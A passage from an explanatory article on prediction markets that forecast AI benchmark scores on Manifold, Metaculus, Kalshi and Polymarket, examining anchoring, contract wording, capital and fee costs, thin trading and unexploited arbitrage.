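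Showing current scores doesn't seem to have lowered prices here. The threshold market's description listed models with scores of at most 8.93%, though a trader pointed out in the comments that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached 18.81%. The ten-range market's description listed no scores, yet its forecast was lower than the threshold market's. If the listed scores did anchor traders, something else outweighed the effect.

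Traders in the ten-range market also argued about the rules. They asked whether models could use web search, and joked about training a model on the exam's public questions, since the contract would pay out on a high score however the developer achieved it. The market's creator rewrote the rules to rely on outside sources instead of his own judgement because he noticed that he was building up a large position.

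By 1 August, the combined price of the ranges above 50% in Manifold's ten-range market had risen from 37% to 57%, while the price of the 30–40% range had fallen from 22% to 13%. Prices had probably moved in the wrong direction, since the record on 2 February 2026 was 38.3%, held by Gemini 3 Pro, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). That figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's leaderboard, and Scale AI's could differ slightly. In the threshold market, the price for passing 50% had fallen to 11% by early December, when Manifold listed 108 traders and 130,000 mana of trading.

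Metaculus users were also too optimistic. In one copy of Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), the median from 14 forecasters was 64.6%. In another copy, the median from 24 forecasters was 55.4%. In October it was 51.9%, about 14 points above the February record. Manifold's ten-range market had a median of about 53% in August, about 15 points too high, with two months less information. These forecasts cover only one outcome and were made on different dates, so they aren't enough to tell which site forecasts better.

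Manifold also displays an expected score for the threshold market. In May it was 53.8%, close to the average of the ranges' midpoints weighted by their probabilities. In December it was −16%, an impossible score, presumably because the program mishandled thresholds that had already settled. It is therefore safer to recalculate the expected score from the prices.

### Contracts for real money

Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade on events for money, mostly use thresholds in their benchmark markets. *Designated Contract Market Products* (2025), a record kept by the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, includes a contract that Kalshi certified on 28 March 2025. The contract is on whether any AI model will score above a given threshold on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, before a given date. The threshold and date are left blank in the filing so that Kalshi can reuse the wording.

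In May 2026, prices on the Polymarket question *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* were 100% for a score of at least 50%, 66% for at least 60% and 25% for at least 70%. These prices imply a 34% chance of a score in the fifties, 41% for the sixties and 25% for anything higher. Traders had exchanged $34,665.

Contracts on the same benchmark can have quite different conditions. Octagon, which publishes automated market analyses, describes a Kalshi contract that pays if any model reaches 60% on Humanity's Last Exam before the end of 2026, as verified on the exam's website. Its price reached 87%. Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55%* describes a contract that pays only if Scale AI's leaderboard lists a Claude model at 55% or more by 30 June 2026. It cost 4 cents. These prices don't necessarily conflict, because the second contract has an earlier deadline,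 covers only one company and depends on Scale AI testing the model in time.

Wording can also leave the test unclear. Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* quotes rules that require 90% "on the FrontierMath Exam", but does not specify whether this includes the hardest group of problems, which Epoch AI added later. Some traders may therefore have been pricing an easier test than other traders were.

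### Costs and displays that shape prices

A prediction market can't hide the crowd's forecast at first, as a Metaculus question can, because the price is the forecast. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, a study of markets on social science research, participants could see the current probability for every hypothesis before they traded. A trader with no firm opinion will tend to treat that number as roughly right, so the first few trades may influence many later ones.

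Opening prices can produce what looks like partition dependence even if traders have no bias. An automated market maker using the standard logarithmic formula starts ten ranges at 10% each. A trader who raises one range from *p* to *p′* loses *b* ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p′*)) if that range doesn't win, where *b* is the market maker's liquidity parameter. With *b* = 1,000, a trader who moves a price from 10% to 30% risks 251 units of money. A trader who believes the probability is 30% but will risk only 100 units stops at about 19%. In a market with few traders, prices can stay close to equal shares for this reason alone. Opening prices can't explain the laboratory results, because those participants traded directly with each other.

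Long contracts tie up money. Suppose an event a year away has a 5% chance of happening, and a trader could earn 4% interest elsewhere. A contract that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen is worth 95 cents on average, but she should pay at most 0.95/1.04, or about 91 cents, for it today. She therefore has no reason to bet against the event unless a contract that pays $1 if it does happen costs more than about 9 cents. A similar trader should pay at most 4.8 cents to bet on the event. The price can stay anywhere between about 4.8 and 9 cents, and an analyst who reads 8 cents as 8% will overstate the probability by more than half.

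In one extreme case, the 0–10% range in Manifold's ten-range market still traded at 1% in May and 0.7% in August, although a model had already scored above 18%. Manifold couldn't settle a single range early, so a trader betting against the 0–10% range at 1% would have tied up 99 mana for months to earn 1.

Fees leave larger pricing errors uncorrected because traders can't profit from fixing them. If each trade costs one cent per contract, an error of less than a cent will persist. Minimum prices also keep unlikely outcomes overpriced. Kalshi's quotes run from 1 to 99 cents, so contracts on five ranges with a 0.1% chance each would cost at least 5 cents together instead of half a cent.

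The benchmark contracts also have little trading. On the FrontierMath question, Struct counted 189 traders and 1,120 transactions worth $58,279, or about $52 per transaction. On Kalshi's Humanity's Last Exam question, traders exchanged 350 contracts, which can't have cost more than $350. A single person could have paid for all of that trading, yet Octagon describes the price as showing "a very high degree of market conviction".

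### Can better-informed traders correct the errors?

Economists have good reason to expect traders to correct biased prices, because anyone who notices that a contract is too cheap can profit by buying it, which raises the price. A few informed traders with enough money could then outweigh many biased ones, which can't happen when an organiser takes the median of a survey.

The laboratory experiment didn't test this argument under the most favorable conditions. Sonnemann and colleagues kept the two groups apart, so nobody could buy the cheap merged range in one and sell the expensive separate ranges in the other. The bank-run markets are harder for economists to explain, since professional traders with a lot of money at stake still left prices too close to equal. But those traders also saw only one division of the scale, so to profit they had to trust their own estimate over everyone else's.

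Other experiments had mixed results. *Field Experiments on Anchoring of Economic Valuations* found that irrelevant numbers affected prices only briefly, and that experienced traders showed little sign of anchoring. In *Behavioural Effects and Market Dynamics in Field and Laboratory Experimental Asset Markets*, prices settled early and stayed wrong, even though half of the participants realised that the market was overpriced. Prices in the anchoring experiment recovered over several market periods, so traders could learn from earlier rounds, whereas a question about one benchmark in one year resolves only once.

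Manifold traders could see both the thresholds and the answer ranges, and could have combined them for an almost certain profit. Buying all five ranges above 50% cost 37 mana, and betting against the 50% threshold cost 45. One of the two bets had to pay 100, for a gain of 18 on an outlay of 82, or 22% in about seven months. The only real risk was that the two markets would settle on different scores. Interest and fees are too small to explain why nobody closed such a large gap. Perhaps nobody noticed it, or nobody thought play money was worth the trouble.

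Real money gives traders more reason to look for mispriced contracts, but the sums involved in benchmark contracts are small. A specialist who knows that a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents could spend $500 on 1,000 of them and expect to make $100, if the price didn't rise as she bought. On Kalshi's Humanity's Last Exam question, her order would have been almost three times the size of all previous trading.
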